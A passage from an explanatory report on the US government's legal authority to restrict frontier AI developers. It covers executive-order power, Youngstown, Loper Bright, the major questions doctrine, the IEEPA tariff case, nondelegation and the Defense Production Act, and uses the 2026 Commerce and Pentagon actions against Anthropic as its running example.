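# The US government's legal authority to restrict frontier AI developers

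## What does the government need before it can restrict an AI developer?

A company can train and sell a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) without a federal permit, because the United States has no general licensing law for advanced AI. Officials who wanted to restrict such a company or compel it to act have turned to laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, chiefly defense production, export control, emergency economic powers and government purchasing. Many of the disputes involve Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict two of those models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline worldwide.

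The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, concluded from that episode that the country has no clear, public process for restricting a privately developed model. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* argues that no specific statute or fixed set of rules binds the executive branch when it penalizes an AI company. Without such a law, companies have no rules to plan around. Officials also lack an obvious power to act, because some law must authorize any order a federal official gives a private company.

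### Where an executive order gets its force

An executive order is a written instruction from the President. No statute gives the President a general power to issue one. According to *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service guide (Richards, 2021), an order has legal effect only if it rests on the President's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on power that Congress has delegated. For example, President Trump's April 2020 order to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic drew its authority from the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute that lets the President direct private industry for national defense.

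The President needs much less to instruct executive branch officials. The June 2026 order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), consists mostly of such instructions. It assigns tasks to agencies, including designing a voluntary review scheme for developers.

Executive orders are also easy to undo. President Biden signed an order on AI safety on October 30, 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

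### The steel seizure

The Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is the leading case on what a President can do without Congress. During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike for April 9, 1952. President Truman believed a stoppage would endanger the war effort, so a few hours before the strike he ordered the Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

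Government lawyers argued that the President had inherent power to avert a national catastrophe, based on the general grant of executive power and his command of the armed forces. They did not rely on a statute. Two statutes allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the lawyers admitted that the government had not met those conditions. They described the procedure in one of the two, the DPA, as "much too cumbersome" for the crisis.

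The Court rejected this by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the President's power "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself", and found it in neither. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected letting Presidents seize plants in labor disputes. Black also held that the need to supply an army did not turn a labor dispute into a military matter. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for the three dissenters, answered that Congress had ordered an enormous rearmament program that depended on steel, and that the President had a duty to carry out that program.

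Later courts have relied more on a concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. Jackson sorted presidential acts into three categories, based on how they relate to what Congress has done. An order to withhold an AI model could fall into any of the three.

*Congress has authorized the act.* The President's authority is greatest here. Suppose the Commerce Department orders a developer to withhold a model from foreign customers, citing a statute that lets it license exports of sensitive technology. The developer can still argue that the order is unconstitutional, but that usually means arguing that the whole federal government, including Congress, lacks the power. The developer often has a better chance arguing that the statute does not cover the order. The June 2026 order to Anthropic raised this question of coverage. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced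 AI Models*, the department cited the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the 2018 statute that authorizes controls on exports with both civilian and military uses, and a regulation on military-intelligence users abroad. The department had never before treated a model itself as the controlled item.

*Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.* Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the President can rely only on independent constitutional powers and the outcome is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory. An order to hold back a model for a few days, because intelligence officials expect a foreign attacker to use it immediately, would fall in this zone if no statute addressed it. A President's claim to power in this zone is stronger if Congress has long tolerated similar actions. Richards cites *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915), in which the Court upheld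 a President's power to set aside public land after Presidents had issued at least 252 such orders without objection from Congress. AI has no comparable history. The law firm HSF Kramer described the June 2026 restriction as the first use of export controls to limit foreign access to frontier models.

*The order conflicts with what Congress wants.* The President's power is then at its weakest, limited to the constitutional powers that Congress cannot restrict. Jackson put the steel seizure in this category because Congress had provided other ways to obtain property and Truman had used none of them. An AI order would fall in the same category if it ignored a limit that Congress had written. For example, the DPA barred a President from using its powers over contracts and allocation to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market without first finding that the material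 was scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs could not otherwise be met. A President who used those powers to keep a model off the market without making both findings would have defied the statute, assuming that a model counts as a "material". The absence of an AI licensing law is weaker evidence of what Congress wants, because a bill that never reaches a vote shows little, whereas Congress rejected a seizure power outright in 1947.

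In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court said that presidential actions fall along a spectrum rather than neatly into three categories. Two of the justices who voted against Truman also left room for emergencies. Justice Tom Clark thought that where Congress had laid down no procedure, the President's power would depend on the gravity of the situation. Justice Harold Burton left open what the President could do in the face of an imminent invasion or attack.

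A government lawyer defending an AI order would probably quote Jackson too. Jackson would give Presidents wide latitude to turn military force against the outside world, but not to turn it on a domestic economic dispute. He doubted that the Constitution made anyone "Commander in Chief of the country, its industries and its inhabitants". On this reasoning, the government could defend an order keeping a model from a foreign intelligence service much more easily than one keeping it from a hospital in Ohio.

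Truman relied on constitutional power alone when he ordered the seizure of the steel mills. Executive orders on domestic matters now seldom rest on that power alone, as Richards observes. Officials usually cite a statute, so the dispute is over what that statute covers.

### Six things officials might want

How much law officials need depends on what they are trying to get from the developer.

The government needs the least to stop buying from a developer, because it is a customer as well as a regulator and has to choose its suppliers. Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* reported that on February 27, 2026, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools. The government still has less freedom than a private buyer, because procurement statutes govern how agencies choose suppliers and when they may exclude one. When the Pentagon went further and labeled Anthropic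 a supply-chain risk, it relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (Section 3252), which lets it exclude suppliers over the risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary.

The government needs no special statute to review a model before release if the developer can refuse, but compulsory review would need a basis in law. Under the June 2026 executive order, developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, already tests models under agreements with developers, though the Atlantic Council notes that it has no authority to restrict them. Critics question how voluntary the present arrangement is. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a de facto licensing system and noted in mid-October that the government had still not published the framework.

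Requiring a developer to provide information is a form of compulsion, so officials need a statute that authorizes it. The Biden administration based its 2023 reporting rule on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which let the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The power to require information does not by itself let an agency forbid a release because of what the developer reports.

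To stop access, the government needs a statute that lets officials prohibit the transaction itself, and the prohibition can extend only as far as the statute allows. The June 2026 order was an is-informed letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency in charge of export controls, uses to tell one company, without a public rulemaking, that it now needs a license for specified transactions. The letter covered foreign persons, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. American customers also lost access to the models, though the letter did not cover them, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

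The government may also try to compel a developer to supply more of its product, or to supply it on different terms. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic, which would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Mondaq's *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* gives the argument for the Pentagon's side, that responsibility for the military's conduct belongs to Congress, the courts and the chain of command, and should not fall to a vendor through its contract. In a passage in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the threat "an enormous escalation" from the Biden administration's use of the act. Biden had relied on Title VII, which covers information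 gathering. Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, under which a President could make companies put government contracts first.

General licensing would require every developer above some threshold to get permission before training or releasing a model. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, written while Biden's order was still in force, surveyed the DPA, export controls, emergency powers and many less likely statutes. It concluded that officials could use them to create parts of a licensing system, but that a full one would almost certainly need new legislation. Section 3(c) of President Trump's June 2026 order rules out reading the order's provisions on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

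### Published weights and hosted access

Several of these statutes apply differently depending on how a developer makes its model available. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model on their own computers. Once a developer publishes the weights, copies spread, and no order to the developer can recall them. With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers and customers use the model over the internet, so the developer can cut off every customer in an evening, as Anthropic did.

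Publication is therefore harder to control in practice, and export law gives the government less authority over it. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the Commerce Department rules that carry out ECRA, generally do not apply to software or data available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. The Institute for Law & AI takes this to mean that the government generally cannot use the EAR to stop the publication of free and open-source software. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate models with published weights.

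A customer in Toronto who uses a hosted model receives its answers but never its weights, so it is not obvious that the developer has exported anything except the answers. In January 2025, BIS created a specific control on the export of certain model weights as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide limits on advanced chips and models. BIS removed that control in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

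### What agencies normally have to do first

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 also governs how agencies use the powers that statutes give them. To make a binding rule, an agency must normally publish a proposal, take public comments and explain its final choice. The rule usually can't take effect until at least 30 days after the final version is published. People harmed by a final agency action can sue, and a court can set the action aside if the agency exceeded its statute, skipped a required step or acted arbitrarily. The President is not an agency under the Act, so people challenging a presidential order usually sue the officials who carry it out.

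The act has exceptions for military and foreign affairs and for urgent cases, and Congress exempted most action under ECRA from the act's requirements. An agency can then move quickly, as BIS did when it filed its chip rule on November 16, 2026, put it into force on November 19, and let the public comment afterwards (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Heath's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) criticized the June 2026 executive order as an attempt to get around ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

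### Main government actions, October 2023 to December 2026

- October 30, 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which requires developers to report on the training and testing of advanced models.
- January 15, 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 20, 2025: President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110.
- January 23, 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.
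- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).
- December 11, 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365, in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
- January 2026: Hegseth directs that all Defense Department AI contracts allow "any lawful use".
- February 24, 2026: Hegseth threatens to invoke the DPA against Anthropic.
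- February 27, 2026: Trump tells federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools.
- March 2026: The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on voluntary review of frontier models.
- June 5, 2026: Trump issues National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on AI for national security agencies.
- June 12, 2026: The Commerce Department imposes a license requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
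- June 26, 2026: The department exempts certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5.
- June 30, 2026: The department lifts the controls on both models.
- September 29, 2026: Trump orders agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.
- October 4, 2026: Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.
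- November 19, 2026: The BIS rule on remote access to advanced chips takes effect and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

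## How do courts decide whether an old statute covers a new technology?

The Defense Production Act and ECRA predate the frontier models that officials now want to control. So does the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that lets the President regulate transactions with a foreign interest during a declared emergency. A judge therefore has to decide whether words such as "material" or "export" cover something the drafters never considered.

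Since 2022 the Supreme Court has made it harder for agencies to win the argument that an old statute covers a new technology. The government still has the most leeway in national security cases, though the justices disagree about how much.

### Judges read the statute for themselves

For forty years, an unclear statute usually helped the agency enforcing it. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), courts had to accept an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute if it was permissible, even if the judges would have read the statute differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to decide every question of law, and that even an unclear statute has a best reading, which judges must find for themselves.

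Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by directing it to define a term or by letting it act where it finds action "appropriate" or "reasonable". Suppose a statute let the Commerce Secretary restrict exports of any technology that the Secretary considers a danger to national security. A judge would decide whether a particular model counts as a technology and whether the transaction counts as an export. The judge would then check that the Secretary had sensible reasons for considering the model dangerous, but would not decide afresh whether it was.

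Judges defer to agencies on findings of fact and choices of policy, because the Administrative Procedure Act requires it. On questions of law, an agency's opinion can persuade a court but doesn't bind it. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* notes that the Supreme Court stressed this several times, relying on a 1944 case, *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* An opinion carries more weight if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent with the agency's earlier views, and if it dates from the statute's passage. The Commerce Department's views on AI models would probably count for little, because the department adopted and then dropped its control on model weights within two years.

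Some scholars doubt that much has changed. An opinion piece in The Daily Signal reports that Adrian Vermeule, a scholar of administrative law, predicts a muted practical effect because courts can still defer when an agency applies the law to particular facts. But applying a law is hard to separate from interpreting it. In *Gray v. Powell* (1941), one of the older cases that Roberts discussed, the Court deferred to an agency's conclusion that a railroad with arrangements at several coal mines was not a coal "producer", but it decided for itself what "other disposal" of coal meant. In an AI case, government lawyers would argue that whether hosted access is an "export" is like the "producer" question, and the developer would argue that it is like the "other disposal" question.

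*Loper Bright* also has a gap for export controls, because it is based on the Administrative Procedure Act and Congress exempted most action under ECRA from that act. A developer challenging an export order may therefore have to bring a narrower kind of lawsuit.

### Very large powers need clear authorization

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to claim a power of vast economic or political significance. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2022. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limit power plants' emissions according to the "best system of emission reduction". Until 2015, the agency always based these limits on what a plant could do to run more cleanly. That year it set limits that no coal plant could meet by installing equipment, because it assumed that utilities would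 shift to other sources and cut coal from 38% of the country's electricity to 27% by 2030.

The Court held that the agency lacked this power. Roberts accepted that agencies in earlier, similar cases had some textual basis for the powers they claimed. But in an "extraordinary" case, he wrote, a plausible reading is not enough, and the agency must point to "clear congressional authorization". This case was extraordinary because the agency had found a new power in a minor, rarely used provision of an old statute, and that power let it restructure a large industry. Congress had also repeatedly declined to enact a similar program.

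The Court had used the same reasoning to stop the Food and Drug Administration from regulating tobacco as a drug and to end a national eviction ban during the pandemic. It has never set a dollar figure or any other threshold for a major question, so lawyers argue by comparison with past cases.

### The tariff case

In 2025, President Trump declared two national emergencies under IEEPA, one over illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China and the other over trade deficits, and imposed tariffs to deal with each. The drug tariffs began at 25% on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10% on most Chinese goods. The trade-deficit tariffs began at 10% or more on imports from every trading partner. After several increases, the combined rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%. The President cited IEEPA's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property.

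On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorize tariffs. The Court affirmed a lower court decision that had invalidated both sets of tariffs at issue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026).

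The parts of Roberts's main opinion that all six justices joined start from the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to tax. A tariff is a tax on imports, and the government conceded that the President has no independent power to impose one in peacetime. IEEPA contains nine verbs, including "block", "regulate" and "prohibit", but never mentions tariffs or duties. Many other statutes let agencies "regulate" something, but the government could not name one in which that included taxing it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, regulates securities trading but cannot tax it. In almost fifty years, no earlier President had used IEEPA to impose a tariff.

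Government lawyers argued that a President who may ban imports must also be able to take the milder step of taxing them. Roberts answered that a tariff is a different kind of measure because it raises money for the Treasury.

That answer limits how much the case helps an AI developer. An order forbidding a company to send a model abroad raises no revenue, and IEEPA expressly lets a President "prohibit" transactions, subject to exceptions. Roberts also declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports.

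Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) explains that the six justices who ruled against the tariffs agreed on the text of IEEPA. Only three of them, Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the doctrine was unnecessary because the government failed the normal test of reading the words in context, with some common sense about how Congress delegates power. Gorsuch replied that this looked remarkably like the major questions doctrine under another name, but Kagan wrote that she had not come to accept the doctrine.

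Even the three justices who used the doctrine disagree about it. Gorsuch treats it as a rule that protects Congress's power by requiring a clear statement. Barrett sees it as part of reading a statute in the ordinary way, since a reasonable reader expects Congress to make the biggest decisions itself. She would accept less obvious signs that Congress had delegated such a decision.

The government argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes, because Congress writes them broadly on purpose. Roberts noted that the Court had rejected a nearly identical argument in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), which struck down the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt. He added that dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still in force, the oldest dating from the Iranian hostage crisis. SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026) interpreted this as a suggestion that courts should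 be skeptical when a President uses an alleged emergency to take over powers reserved for Congress.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting with Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, argued that Congress had authorized the tariffs clearly enough. President Nixon had defended a 10% import surcharge under an earlier statute with the same words, and a specialized appeals court had upheld it two years before Congress reused those words in IEEPA. Kavanaugh also argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs, where the Court had never applied it before.

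Roberts agreed that the President has some independent powers abroad and that Congress often means to allow flexibility there. He rejected an exception to the doctrine for tariffs because Congress alone has the power to impose them in peacetime. He did not decide how the doctrine applies to other powers that involve foreign affairs. Gorsuch's view was more favorable to the government. He wrote that the doctrine does not apply when a President uses only constitutional powers, and that it may have less force where the President's powers overlap with those of Congress.

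Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined what Roberts wrote about emergencies and foreign affairs, so it does not bind lower courts as a majority opinion would. Judging by these opinions, a developer who invoked the doctrine against an order aimed at a foreign adversary would start with three justices opposed. Gorsuch's vote would depend on whether the order drew on a power that the President shares with Congress. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson do not accept a special rule requiring Congress to speak clearly, so the developer would have to persuade them on the ordinary meaning of the statute.

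### Can Congress give away too much?

A developer can also challenge the statute itself under the nondelegation doctrine, which requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when it delegates power. The Supreme Court last used the doctrine to strike down laws in 1935, including one that let the executive branch ban shipments of certain oil.

*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) shows how leniently the Supreme Court judges whether Congress has delegated too much power to an agency. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect money from telecommunications carriers to subsidize service for groups such as poor households and rural areas, without setting a rate or a cap. The Court upheld the law 6–3. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that Congress must make clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's power, and that the Court has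 almost always found that Congress did so. Congress must give more guidance for a power that affects the whole economy than for a narrow technical one, such as defining which grain elevators count as "country elevators".

A post on Notice & Comment, a *Yale Journal on Regulation* blog, observed that all three main opinions stressed this sliding scale, which lower courts may develop further. Another post there argued that the justices are losing interest in a stricter test, most likely because the end of *Chevron* and the rise of the major questions doctrine already deal with their worries about broad delegations.

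Kavanaugh made a similar point in a concurring opinion. He added that in national security, nondelegation has an even smaller role and the major questions doctrine does not reflect what Congress normally intends. In his view, Congress usually wants the President to have flexibility to protect the country, and writes limits into a statute when it wants them. No other justice joined that opinion, but eight months later two joined his dissent in the tariff case, which made the same argument about foreign affairs.

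### The argument for deferring on national security

Older cases support Kavanaugh's view. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), the Court upheld a law that let the President ban arms sales to two countries at war in South America. In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), it upheld the State Department's refusal to allow travel to Cuba under a broadly worded passport law, explaining that Congress must "paint with a brush broader" in foreign affairs than in domestic ones. Threats change faster than Congress can list them, so on this argument, Congress may have intended a statute to cover AI models even if it doesn't mention them.

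Some security statutes contain very broad language, and courts have enforced it. A 1962 trade law lets the President "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security and take whatever action he considers necessary to do so. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), the Court held that this power included charging license fees on imported oil. In the tariff case, Roberts distinguished that law from IEEPA partly because IEEPA grants no comparable discretion. An official restricting an AI model would therefore be in a much stronger legal position under a statute that contains such language.

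Courts have more reason to defer to the executive branch on facts than on law. If intelligence officials conclude that a model would help a foreign military break into power grids, a judge has little basis for disagreeing, and much of the evidence may be secret. But a finding of danger does not give the executive branch a power that the statute leaves out. In the tariff case, the majority struck down the tariffs without questioning the President's findings about drugs and trade deficits.

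Gorsuch objects that a general exception for foreign affairs would have no clear limit. Almost any large problem crosses borders, including climate change, the problem in *West Virginia v. EPA*. Under a broad exception, a President could point to some effect abroad and take over powers that the Constitution gives to Congress. Kavanaugh replied that Gorsuch's alternative is unworkable because nobody has settled which powers the President holds independently. Neither view has a majority, and a case about a frontier model could force the Court to choose between them.

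### A licensing order, test by test

Suppose the Commerce Department cites the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) to order that no company may release a model scoring above a set level on tests of hacking ability without a department license. The order covers both published weights and hosted access, for customers in the United States and abroad.

The order would probably fail on an ordinary reading of ECRA, which authorizes controls on exports. Selling a hospital in Ohio access to a model is not an export. The department could reply that any public release will reach foreigners. That is reasonable for weights posted online, but the department's own regulations generally do not control published software, and a company selling hosted access can try to screen its customers. After *Loper Bright*, the department could not win just by showing that its reading was permissible.

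If a judge did find the text unclear, the major questions doctrine would make the department's position worse. Gorsuch and Kavanaugh both use four signs to judge whether Congress gave clear authorization, although they disagreed about how the signs applied to tariffs:

- *Is the power new?* Yes. The department has never used ECRA to license the domestic release of a model.
- *How have officials read the statute before?* They have used it to control exports, which does not help the department.
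- *Does the agency have the right expertise?* Partly. The department has long experience with export licenses and has an office that tests models, but it does not normally decide which products are safe for Americans to use.
- *Is the language vague or indirect?* The word "export" is clear enough, but it does not naturally cover domestic sales.

The department's one good answer would be that Congress had repeatedly declined to enact something like the EPA's program in *West Virginia v. EPA*, whereas it has never voted down a licensing system for AI. Even so, the order would affect customers throughout the economy, and the costs in *West Virginia* ran to billions of dollars. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) studied a similar scheme, which would require government approval to train a model, publish its weights or offer access to it. They concluded that Congress would have to pass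 a new statute first, because of the major questions doctrine and other rules of administrative law.

Calling the order a national security measure would help the department defend the hacking threshold. A court would probably accept the department's finding that models above the threshold are dangerous, if the department explained how it chose the threshold. The court would still ask where ECRA mentions domestic releases.

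A narrower order would have a much better chance if the department required a license only for sending the weights abroad or giving foreign customers access. Sending weights to a foreign buyer looks like an export in the ordinary sense, though hosted access is harder to classify. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito would probably not apply the major questions doctrine. Gorsuch might, because he cited a scholar's view that the President has no independent power to regulate foreign commerce directly. An order limited to foreign military and intelligence services would be even safer, because it is closer to the President's role as commander in chief.

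Nondelegation would probably not defeat either order by itself. If a court read ECRA broadly enough to cover domestic releases, the developer could argue that Congress had delegated control of a whole industry with guidance meant for exports. The Supreme Court has rejected such arguments for ninety years. The developer would have more success using the point to argue for a narrow reading of "export", because judges prefer interpretations that avoid constitutional problems. Roberts reasoned similarly about tariffs when he argued that if "regulate" included taxing, IEEPA would also let the President tax exports, which the Constitution forbids.

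## What can the Defense Production Act compel or forbid?

An export statute is a poor basis for controlling what a developer sells to Americans. The Defense Production Act (DPA) covers companies' domestic business, and both the Biden and Trump administrations have turned to it for AI.

Congress passed the Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, and modeled it on the emergency powers of the Second World War. Three of its seven original titles remain. Title I covers government orders and the distribution of goods. Title III lets the government pay companies to expand production. Title VII contains supporting powers, including one to gather information. Under Title III, the government could attach safety conditions to federal money, but a developer could turn the money down. The disputes over AI therefore concern Titles I and VII.

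The President may use the Act to promote the "national defense". In 1950 that meant military and atomic energy programs. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025) describes how Congress widened the definition to cover energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and the protection of critical infrastructure after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Critical infrastructure includes computer systems so vital that their destruction would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy or public health. A model that can break into power grids therefore has a plausible connection to the Act, and a much stronger one than a model that puts office workers out of a job.

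Presidents have used the Act for purposes with little connection to war. Clinton and George W. Bush used it to keep electricity and natural gas flowing to California utilities, and Biden used it in 2022 to speed up baby formula production, according to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). Grabow (2026) calls the Act "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" in *The Defense Production Act*.

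### Requiring information from developers

Section 4.2 of Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for highly capable general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. Until the department set its own threshold, the order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies had to report continually on how they trained these models and kept the training secure, who held the model weights and how those weights were protected, and how the models performed in red-teaming (tests in which people try to make a model behave dangerously).

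According to the Institute for Law & AI, the department announced on social media that it had begun requiring safety test results by late January 2024. In September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent rule that would require quarterly reports. BIS had not finalized the rule when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

The legal basis for the reporting duty was section 705, which lets the President collect information to administer the Act or to study the capabilities of American industry. BIS, which had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994, has mostly used section 705 for one-time surveys of defense-related industries, so an open-ended duty to report was unusual. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected even to the surveys, saying that using section 705 for them in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses.

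Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some industry groups argued that Biden had exceeded his authority under the Act. Some said the Act is about production, not restriction, and others said AI was not a national emergency. The Institute for Law & AI found both arguments legally dubious, because the reporting rule did not stop anyone from releasing a model and the Act covers peacetime preparation as well as emergencies.

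Mehra's better objection concerned the order's purpose. Biden had justified the order partly by the need to label AI-generated content and to reduce fraud, discrimination and job losses, which have little to do with the country's capacity to produce what its defense requires. Mehra also considered the security risks too speculative. But the reports covered training, weights and safety tests, which are much more closely related to defense than the order's broader aims. A court might well have upheld a demand for the results of hacking tests, but none ruled on the question before Trump rescinded the order.

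It would be harder to use section 705 to make a developer hand over a model for testing. In May 2026, when the Trump administration was considering a review system for frontier models, Ball and Frazier argued in *Kicking the Tires* (2026) that compelled disclosure of a model "does not fit neatly into any DPA authorities". They read Title VII as a set of administrative provisions that help officials find weak points in supply chains. The government has an argument from the text, because section 705 allows inspection of "premises, or property" as well as books and records. But section 705 mentions only inspection, and running thousands of tests on a model is quite different from inspecting the server that stores it.

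Title VII also allows companies to cooperate in ways that would normally risk an antitrust suit. Under section 708, companies can make voluntary agreements for national defense with the President's approval, which gives them a defense in antitrust cases for actions that carry out those agreements. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* describes a June 2026 memo that invoked this power to address bottlenecks in munitions production. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that AI developers could use section 708 to agree on safety standards, or to agree to pause or pace increases in the size of training runs. The government could not use it to force a developer to join.

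### The power to direct contracts and supplies

The Act's strongest powers are in Title I, at 50 U.S.C. § 4511(a). The President can require a company to put contracts that "promote the national defense" ahead of its other work, and can "require acceptance and performance" of such contracts by any company capable of carrying them out. The President can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the President considers necessary or appropriate for national defense.

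Six federal agencies use these powers under regulations that BIS administers. An agency gives a contract one of two priority ratings, DO or DX. The supplier has to fill rated orders before unrated ones, and DX orders before DO orders. Defense procurement officials regularly rate contracts, including those for software and IT services.

Officials have used the allocation power far less. During the Korean War, the government used it to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian production. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites a finding by James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, that officials have barely used the power since then. Rozenshtein wrote that both Trump and Biden used it to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the Institute for Law & AI wrote that the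 Biden administration never invoked it. In one clear example, from April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used the power to stop companies from exporting certain masks and gloves without its approval.

Under section 4511(b), the President can use the Act to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after making two findings. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. The second is that meeting defense needs in any other way would disrupt normal civilian distribution enough to cause appreciable hardship.

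The Act defines "materials" to include products and technical information, so model weights could qualify. Hosted access is harder to classify. The government would probably call it a service to avoid the limit in section 4511(b), which mentions only materials.

### Hegseth's threat to Anthropic

Hegseth made the threat at a meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Tuesday, February 24, 2026, and gave the company until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Officials said that if Anthropic refused, it could lose its contract, and the Pentagon might label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the DPA.

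The Pentagon originally signed a contract that included Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Those limits conflicted with Hegseth's January directive, which gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts. The Pentagon said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that operate without human involvement, but it objected to a supplier imposing its own limits on lawful military uses.

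The Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected to the threat in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, saying that Congress had passed the Act to mobilize the country's resources for emergencies and national security. Some Republicans had called it "overreach" when Biden used the Act only to require reports.

Rozenshtein also thought the Pentagon's two threats were hard to reconcile. Labeling a company a supply-chain risk would imply that the military should avoid it, while a DPA order would imply that the company is essential to the military. Government lawyers could reply that depending on an essential supplier that might refuse to cooperate is itself a risk.

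The Pentagon did not get its terms by the deadline, but it designated the company a supply-chain risk under a different law instead of using the DPA, so no court has decided what the DPA would have let Hegseth compel. The answer depends on what he would have demanded, and there are three main possibilities.

### Could the Pentagon demand priority access?

Title I clearly would have allowed the Pentagon to order Anthropic to process the Pentagon's requests to Claude before those of other customers. The government would have been buying the same product as other customers and getting it sooner, much as it does with other software. Anthropic was already selling to the military, and their dispute was not about priority.

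### Could it demand the same model without contractual limits?

Rozenshtein thought the Pentagon would most likely demand Claude without the contract's limits on military use, which would not require Anthropic to change the model itself.

Government lawyers would argue that Claude without Anthropic's usage limits is still the same product, because the weights and capabilities would be identical and only the terms of sale would differ. Anthropic would answer that the limits are part of the service and that it doesn't offer Claude to anyone without them. On that view, the Pentagon would be demanding a product that Anthropic doesn't sell.

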